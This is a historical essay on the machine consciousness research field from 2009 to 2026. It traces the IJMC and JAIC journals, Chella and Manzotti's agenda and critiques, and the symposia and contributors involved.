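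The first issue had eleven articles, listed in Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC*, and a review by Chella of a book by Aleksander, who had written the opening article. Two of the others took opposing positions on what a model of consciousness could be. Baars and Franklin's *Consciousness Is Computational* used LIDA as its example. In *The strength of weak artificial consciousness*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth defended the weak program, arguing that models of the brain mechanisms that may underlie consciousness could yield "explanatory correlates." Unlike ordinary correlates, which are brain activity that accompanies an experience, these would also help to explain some general property of experience, such as its unity. Seth didn't think strong artificial consciousness was impossible in principle, but he wrote that nobody had credibly illustrated it and that it was less likely to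 advance our understanding.

If Baars and Franklin were right that consciousness is computational, a complete enough simulation would be conscious, much as a simulated addition is an addition. Seth's position is that a model can explain something about experience even if it feels nothing, just as a weather model can explain a storm without producing rain. This is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on whether Baars and Franklin were right.

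### What a conscious robot would have to do

The organizers, Chella and Manzotti, published *Machine Consciousness: A Manifesto for Robotics* (2009) in the first issue. They presented machine consciousness as a new way to approach questions that AI and robotics had not answered satisfactorily, and set out its objectives from the standpoint of someone building a conscious robot. They developed this agenda goal by goal in their 2011 survey. They admitted there that an implementable model of consciousness was "still to be conceived," so they described what a conscious machine should achieve. They chose goals that were prominent in the field's literature and that traditional cognitive science had failed to explain convincingly.

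Chella and Manzotti began with coupling to the environment, which requires a robot's goals and internal states to be about things in the world where it acts. In the mildest version, the robot's body does some of what a program would otherwise have to do. They thought this had worked well for walking, running and grasping, but saw little sign that it would produce higher mental abilities. The most radical version was phenomenal externalism, Manzotti's own position.

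An autonomous and resilient robot has to make its own choices and keep going when something unexpected happens. Chella and Manzotti cited as an example the work of the roboticist Josh Bongard and his colleagues on machines that can rebuild their internal model of themselves. Chella and Manzotti conceded that people perform most repetitive skills better without thinking about them, but suggested that consciousness keeps all of an agent's mental processes working toward a common goal, which would matter most in unfamiliar situations.

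Semantics means that the robot's symbols must mean something to the robot itself. A variable in a bank's computer stands for someone's balance only because people use it that way. Storing "president" and "USA" next to "Obama" doesn't give the name a meaning for the robot, because those are just more words. Chella and Manzotti noticed that human beings, the only systems known to have meanings of their own, are also conscious. They suspected that building a conscious agent might be the only way to get real semantics. Their guess relies on a single kind of example. People are also alive and social, and any of these traits might be what matters.

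Chella and Manzotti treated motivation as a separate goal. A robot that collects Coke cans may get better at it, but collecting cans remains its purpose, because learning usually changes how a machine pursues its goals, not the goals themselves. Teenagers, by contrast, develop new goals all the time, many only loosely connected to any instinct. Chella and Manzotti thought a conscious robot should be able to do the same, though they acknowledged that engineers usually want a machine that sticks to the goals they gave it.

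To integrate information, the robot has to combine its separate streams of data into a single view of the world. When someone walks across our field of view, the brain activity moves from one hemisphere to the other, but we don't see a seam in the middle. Chella and Manzotti found no satisfactory explanation of this, though they considered Tononi's theory a promising approach. Attention, which requires the robot to select which part of its surroundings to process, was the most manageable goal because control theory already offered ways to do that. They followed Taylor's CODAM model but doubted that attention alone was enough for consciousness.

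The remaining problem was phenomenal experience, which requires the robot to feel something. Chella and Manzotti could not say what an engineer should build to achieve this. The available methods reproduced the *structure* of experience. Chrisley, for example, proposed using robots to specify what an experience is like when words are inadequate. Chella and Manzotti hoped such work would at least show that some supposedly indescribable features of experience are really features of how perception is organized.

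The list is useful to a roboticist, but it may not be about consciousness. Chella and Manzotti pointed out that researchers in artificial life and several other fields were working on the same problems without necessarily describing them as problems of consciousness. They also quoted an article in which Koch and Tononi argued that consciousness doesn't seem to require memory, self-reflection, or even sensing the world and acting in it. If that is right, a machine could fail at coupling and autonomy and still be conscious. Chella and Manzotti quoted the article to show how uncertain the requirements were, but it also raises a serious objection to their choice of goals.

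### Who kept coming back

Comparing the contributors to the first issue with those to the symposium and to the 2007 book, whose chapters Aleksander and colleagues had reviewed, gives a rough idea of who belonged to Chella's circle. These are the people who wrote for at least two of the three:

| Contributors | Book, January 2007 | Symposium, November 2007 | IJMC, June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander, Chella, López, Manzotti, Sanz | yes | yes | yes |
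| Gaglio, Morton, Parisi, Tagliasco | yes | yes | no |
| Taylor | yes | no | yes |
| P. Boltuc, Chrisley, D'Mello, Franklin, Hernández, Ramamurthy, Samsonovich | no | yes | yes |

Only five people appear in the book, the symposium and the journal's first issue. They are the two organizers, Aleksander, and Sanz and Ignacio López, who work on control systems and wrote together each time. Still, nine of the first issue's eleven articles had at least one author from the book or the symposium; the exceptions were Seth's and Eva Hudlicka's. The group had also become less Italian. Franklin and Tononi, who were missing from the book, came to the symposium in Arlington, and Baars joined Franklin in the journal.

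So Chella and Manzotti could bring researchers back and attract new ones. But the table only counts venues that the two ran or edited, so it can't show that these researchers would have been less active without Chella and Manzotti. Aleksander and Franklin had already written for Holland's 2003 volume, and Chrisley had run the Hatfield symposium. A name on a contents page also doesn't show that a researcher changed their work because of people they met through these venues.

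### From Sloman's alternative to the last issue

The later history of Sloman's invited talk is a better sign of influence. He revised it as *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness*, and in June 2010 the journal built its third issue around the paper, with commentaries by other researchers (*Third Issue of the IJMC*, 2010). Sloman (2010) argued that many debates about consciousness seem endless because the concepts are confused, and that technical terms such as "phenomenal consciousness" don't help because each author uses them differently. He wanted researchers to study many kinds of minds, natural and artificial, and what each can do, instead of concentrating on adult humans. Chella's venues gave this criticism of the field's basic vocabulary a prominent place. After reading the commentaries, Sloman realized that some of his assumptions were unclear or not widely accepted, so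 he wrote a background paper and an online tutorial to explain them.

Chella also presented the field to AI researchers who did not specialize in it. On 11 July 2010 he taught a tutorial at AAAI's main conference in Atlanta that required no prior knowledge and covered philosophical issues, models, working systems and open questions. The announcement, Conscious Robots' *Tutorial on AI and Machine Consciousness at AAAI Conference by Antonio Chella*, describes him as an associate editor of the *Artificial Intelligence Journal* and a cofounder of IJMC.

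Some later issues collected papers from meetings that other people had organized. Conscious Robots lists one with selected papers from a 2011 AISB workshop on self, integration and explanation, and another with papers from BICA, a conference series on biologically inspired cognitive architectures. In June 2012 the journal published a *Special Issue on Mind Uploading*, the idea of transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer, with Ben Goertzel and Matthew Iklé as guest editors. The subject was far removed from museum robots, but it fit the promise of provocative theories. The issue included an article on the fundamentals of whole brain emulation, reproducing an entire brain in software.

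The journal's last issue under its original name was the second of volume 6, in 2014. PhilArchive lists among its articles one by Michael Graziano and Taylor Webb on attention schema theory, a major theory in which consciousness is the brain's simplified internal model of its own attention. The encyclopedia entry *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness* describes the following years only as a "period of inactivity" and doesn't explain why publication stopped. The journal resumed in 2020 under a different name.

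## The 2019 symposium, the renamed journal and a new editor, 2018 to 2026

Four years after IJMC's last issue, Manzotti and Chella (2018) attacked most of the field they had helped to organize. In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Consciousness and the Intermediate Level Fallacy*, they argued that the usual approaches explain something other than consciousness. The first half of the title adapts "good old-fashioned AI," a nickname for the symbolic programs of AI's early decades.

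### The intermediate level fallacy

The fallacy begins when a researcher picks a process that science can study and that seems to lie between matter and experience. The researcher then weakens the idea of consciousness until it looks like nothing more than that process.

One of their examples was global workspace theory. An engineer can build a workspace, but the theorist then claims that being conscious simply is having information centrally available. Manzotti and Chella replied that nobody had given a reason why centrally available information could not be unconscious. The theory may explain very well how a mind accesses its information, but it leaves experience as puzzling as before. It also raises the questions of what exactly the intermediate level is and how it relates to consciousness.

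Against Tononi's theory, they argued that information is a way of describing causes and effects, as a meridian is a way of describing the globe, and not a physical thing that a detector could measure. In their example, an engineer can calculate how much information a CD-ROM holds only by assuming that a standard player will read it. The example is less damaging to Tononi than it looks, because he calculates Φ from the difference that the parts of a system can make to one another, without assuming an outside reader. Their other objection is stronger. Tononi pointed out that integrated information and consciousness both have unity, but a shared feature doesn't show that one constitutes the other.

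Manzotti and Chella found theories that emphasize the body no better. They asked what makes an object a body, and observed that a washing machine also reacts to stimuli and takes in, processes and expels things. If an object is a body only when it belongs to a subject, then the theory assumes the subject it was supposed to explain. Enactivists, who hold that perceiving is a way of acting, similarly struggle to distinguish an action from a mere movement without mentioning a conscious agent.

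Manzotti and Chella also rejected the distinction between weak and strong machine consciousness, a compromise Seth had defended in the first issue of Chella's journal. They thought it let researchers work on functions while waiting for someone else to make a breakthrough on experience. Seth had since proposed the "real problem" of matching people's descriptions of their experiences to mechanisms in the brain. Manzotti and Chella answered that both the descriptions and the mechanisms are objective facts, so even a complete match would not explain experience. But Seth had said openly that he was not trying to explain why experience exists, so it is hard to call his failure to explain it a fallacy.

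The argument resembles Dietrich's complaint about hopeful naming and the 2008 objection to Cicerobot's "conscious perception loop." It also applies to Cicerobot itself, because in 2007 Chella and Macaluso took a simulated image, which they knew how to produce, and wrote that it constituted the robot's phenomenal experience. In 2018 Manzotti and Chella wrote that no one had claimed that anything close to a feeling had occurred in an artifact, but the 2007 statement about Cicerobot comes fairly close to such a claim.

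They blamed all this on the hard problem, and said that accepting it was the main reason robot consciousness had not progressed. If experience is something beyond the physical facts, then no one can design a robot to have it and no instrument can detect it. They proposed to treat consciousness as an ordinary physical property that is located in space and time and affects other things. For the details, they turned to Manzotti's view that the experience of a yellow banana is the banana itself.

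They now had replies to some standard objections. They suggested that dreams and hallucinations consist of new combinations of real objects that the person met earlier and that still have effects through the brain, though they admitted that this needed much more discussion. A banana can look different to a color-blind person, they argued, because physical properties are relative, just as one car has different speeds relative to different observers.

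Manzotti and Chella rejected the hard problem, yet they tested every rival theory by asking why its process should produce experience, which is the hard problem. Their own theory doesn't obviously pass this test. They would say that the banana doesn't produce the experience because it *is* the experience, but a workspace theorist can say the same about the broadcast. A banana also affects a kitchen scale, and presumably no experience occurs there. They required a body with sensory, motor and cognitive abilities to bring the objects together, which looks a lot like another intermediate level.

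The article's practical consequences were smaller than its tone suggests. They conceded that a designer with the wrong theory might still build a conscious robot, because the machine's physical structure would determine whether it was conscious. For researchers who accepted their view, they recommended developmental robotics, which studies how a robot's abilities and its relations with its surroundings grow over time. In 2020 they published another paper on recurring conceptual mistakes that block the field's progress.

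### Thirteen papers on humanoid robots

The 2018 article was one of thirteen in *Consciousness in Humanoid Robots* (2019), a collection from the open-access publisher Frontiers. Chella edited it with Angelo Cangelosi of the University of Manchester, Giorgio Metta of the Italian Institute of Technology and Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. In their editorial, Chella, Cangelosi and colleagues (2019) gave the field the aims of building robots with forms of "experiential and functional consciousness" inspired by biological consciousness, and of using robots to understand consciousness in people and animals.

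Not all the editors believed the first aim was achievable. Bringsjord disputes that robots can have experiences. In 2007 he published an article offering a billion dollars for a conscious robot, while warning that an honest person would have to decline. He works instead on what he calls cognitive consciousness, which he defines by formal axioms.

Many of the other contributors described the kind of mechanism that Manzotti and Chella had just criticized. Graziano proposed a robot with a rich internal model of consciousness. It would attribute consciousness to itself and to the people around it, and use the model to predict what those people would do. Alan Winfield wanted robots to test their possible actions in a simulation that included other agents, extending what Cicerobot had done with museum furniture. Christian Balkenius and three colleagues designed a memory system that could run without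 sensory input, for planning or daydreaming. One of the colleagues was Gärdenfors, whose conceptual spaces Chella had used since the 1990s. James Reggia and his co-authors looked for "computational correlates" of consciousness, by analogy with the brain activity that accompanies experience, and suggested that a robot's top-down control of its working memory might be one.

So Chella published an attack on the field alongside the work it criticized. In 2010 he had similarly given Sloman most of an issue to argue that the field's vocabulary was confused.

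### Stanford, March 2019

Chella and Manzotti's second AAAI symposium, "Towards Conscious AI Systems," opened at Stanford University three days after the editorial came out and ran from 25 to 27 March 2019, in parallel with eight others. This time they had three co-chairs: Gamez, by then at Middlesex University, Patrick Lincoln of the research institute SRI International, and Jonathan Pfautz of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two members of Lincoln's laboratory, Rushby and Sanchez (2018), had already reported in *Technology and Consciousness* on eight workshops, held in the summer of 2017, on whether machines could be conscious and what would follow if they were. All five organizers edited the symposium's proceedings, *Towards Conscious AI Systems* (CEUR-WS, 2018), which Chella submitted to the publisher three months before the meeting.

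The call for papers, ISPR's *Towards Conscious AI Systems*, listed sixteen topics. Many, such as embodied systems, computational models and the philosophy of mind, would have fitted the 2007 program. Ethics and trust were more of a departure, because the four approaches in the 2007 overview all concerned how consciousness works or how an engineer might build it.

Measurement was also on the list. Tononi had already spoken about it in 2007, but Chella and Gamez gave a new reason for it in their account of the symposium, part of Baldini, Barrett and colleagues (2019), *Reports of the AAAI 2019 Spring Symposium Series*. They wrote that measurement was becoming more important because many people worried that AI systems could gain consciousness. People would now need a measure to reassure or warn the public, as well as to tell engineers whether they had succeeded.

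The organizers had also adjusted their case for the field to the AI of the time. By 2019 most AI systems learned from large amounts of data, and the organizers argued in the call that thinking about consciousness exposed gaps in this approach. One topic was whether conscious AI systems should use symbols or deep neural networks.

Gamez outlined a classification of machine consciousness that ran from outward behavior to experience, like the one in his 2008 review. Minoru Asada of Osaka University discussed artificial pain as a basis for empathy and morality in robots. Bringsjord and Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu presented their axioms for cognitive consciousness and a way to measure it. Chella and Gamez reported that ethics led to lively debate. John Sullins and John Murray discussed an architecture for "artificial wisdom" in conscious AI systems.

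Chella presented a robot architecture that emulates inner speech, the silent talk people direct at themselves. The Frontiers editorial had listed inner speech among the functions of a conscious subject, citing the psychologist Alain Morin, who has studied its links with self-awareness. A robot that talks to itself may therefore have one more of these functions.

The first of two admissions in the account of the symposium is that the field still had no regular conference or workshop, eighteen years after Banbury. Other people had organized separate meetings since 2007, but some were open only to a limited number of invited participants.

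The second admission came from the plenary discussion, where participants mainly argued that a lack of significant funding held the field back. They attributed this partly to cultural factors in certain countries and partly to the absence of any obvious way to make money from the technology. Researchers in a small field are likely to say they need more money, and Chella and Gamez gave no figures. A year earlier, Manzotti and Chella had named acceptance of the hard problem as the main obstacle. Both could hold the field back, but they need different remedies. More money would let engineers build more workspaces and attention controllers, but if the 2018 argument is right, none of these would explain experience.

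### The journal returns under a new name

World Scientific brought the journal back in 2020 as the Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness (JAIC), dropping the phrase "machine consciousness" from the title. Chella was again editor-in-chief. The numbering continued from IJMC, so the first new volume was volume 7.

The aims had changed as well. IJMC's statement had promised to bring a scattered field together and had given reasons for the research. Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness' *Aims & Scope* instead describes four kinds of contribution:

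- work inspired by biological consciousness, or on theoretical questions about it, that helps to build robots and AI systems with "forms of functional consciousness";
- work that uses robots and AI systems to model the biological mechanisms of consciousness;
- work on the ethical problems that arise where AI and consciousness meet, and on the effects on society;
- work that combines AI with consciousness studies.

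The first aim is narrower than the one in the Frontiers editorial, which covered experiential as well as functional consciousness. It also fits poorly with the 2018 article, in which Chella and Manzotti called it a delusion to think that researchers could work on functions and leave experience for later. The wording may reflect the practical needs of a journal more than any change of mind, since a journal has to accept papers from people who disagree with its editor, and reviewers can check functional consciousness.

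The journal still published work on experience. In 2021 JAIC published *Artificial suffering*, in which the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued for a global moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, meaning the creation of artificial experience. The article falls under the third aim, and its argument assumes that machines might one day feel something.

Under Chella, JAIC had thirteen advisers and a sixteen-member editorial board, according to World Scientific's *Editorial Board*. At least eight of these 29 people had contributed to the Frontiers collection or taken part in the Stanford symposium, including Bringsjord, Cangelosi, Gamez and Manzotti. The advisers included Sanz, who had been in the Agrigento book, and David Chalmers, whose hard problem Manzotti and Chella had mainly blamed for the field's troubles. Chella could persuade these people to lend their names, but the list doesn't show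 how much work each of them did.

Scopus, a large commercial database of academic literature, indexes the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, according to the journal's home page. This helps authors because many universities use such databases to evaluate researchers. Indexing makes the articles easier to find and count, but it is weak evidence of how much anyone uses them.

Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist who runs the Japanese company Araya and had served on Chella's editorial board, succeeded Chella as editor-in-chief. He announced his new role on Bluesky on 2 August 2025. The journal's home page still named Chella in late May 2024, so the change happened between those dates, and the wording of the announcement suggests that it was recent.

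Kanai works on the journal's subject himself. In October 2025 he posted an essay with Yuwei Sun and Manuel Baltieri on the idea that artificial consciousness may require always-on systems with a continuous stream of computation. A month later the company Araya was recruiting about twenty postdoctoral researchers to work on decoding brain activity and on computational models and mathematical theories of consciousness. It was hiring for this kind of research although the participants at Stanford had complained that nobody could make money from it.

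### The meetings of 2026

AAAI held its next symposium on the subject, "Machine Consciousness: Integrating Theory, Technology, and Philosophy," in Burlingame, California, from 7 to 9 April 2026. It was one of seven AAAI symposia that spring (AAAI, 2026). An attendee's essay, *AAAI Symposium on Machine Consciousness*, describes it as an event by the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC) and lists Kanai, the AI researcher Joscha Bach and the philosopher Robert Long among the well-known participants. Neither CIMC's announcement nor AAAI's proceedings page names the organizing committee, so it is unclear whether Chella was involved in the symposium.

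The subjects that had been additions in 2019 were central by 2026. Measurement and "normative implications," which covers ethics and governance, were two of the five themes of CIMC's *AAAI 2026 Spring Symposium*. CIMC was also hiring research engineers and inviting research proposals.

Some of the talks would have given Manzotti and Chella new examples of the intermediate level fallacy. According to the attendee, one claim was that consciousness is simply learning over time. This takes a process that engineers understand and reduces consciousness to it, which are the two steps of the fallacy. The attendee preferred a weaker version, in which consciousness is a kind of learning algorithm, and dismissed the hard problem as a distraction because nobody can measure what it refers to. Manzotti and Chella also wanted to get rid of the hard problem, but because they thought it rested on a false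 picture of the physical world.

Organizers presented two other meetings that year as beginnings. *MC0001*, a conference in Berkeley at the end of May, was subtitled "The Founding Assembly for Machine Consciousness Research." Its organizers called it the first coordinated conference on how to construct conscious systems "under a computational paradigm." The qualification is necessary because researchers had been meeting to discuss how to build conscious machines for 25 years. In October Manzotti, but not Chella, was one of the three organizers of MMM-ConAI's *1st Workshop on Consciousness and AI* in Perugia, which also covered ethics and law.

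Chella had an organizing role, as one of nine program committee members, at a symposium on AI, consciousness and ethics at the University of Sussex on 1 and 2 July 2026, part of that year's AISB convention. *Call for abstracts* (Kossowska, 2026) had already listed him on the committee in January. Torrance was the chair, and Clowes was also on the committee. Both had helped to run the 2005 Hatfield symposium, where Chella was only a contributor.

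About thirty people or groups submitted abstracts, and the committee chose fifteen for talks. AISB's provisional program includes a talk by Arianna Pipitone, Mario De Caro and Chella, "Inner Speech for Ethics by Design: From Moral Judgment to Artificial Wisdom." It also lists Chella in the closing round table, with Seth, Chrisley, Shanahan and the philosopher Kristina Šekrst. One question for the symposium was whether there should be a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness, and Torrance cites Metzinger's JAIC article for that proposal in his introduction. He also cites his own 2012 IJMC article on the possibility that superintelligent machines might be "super-conscious" too.
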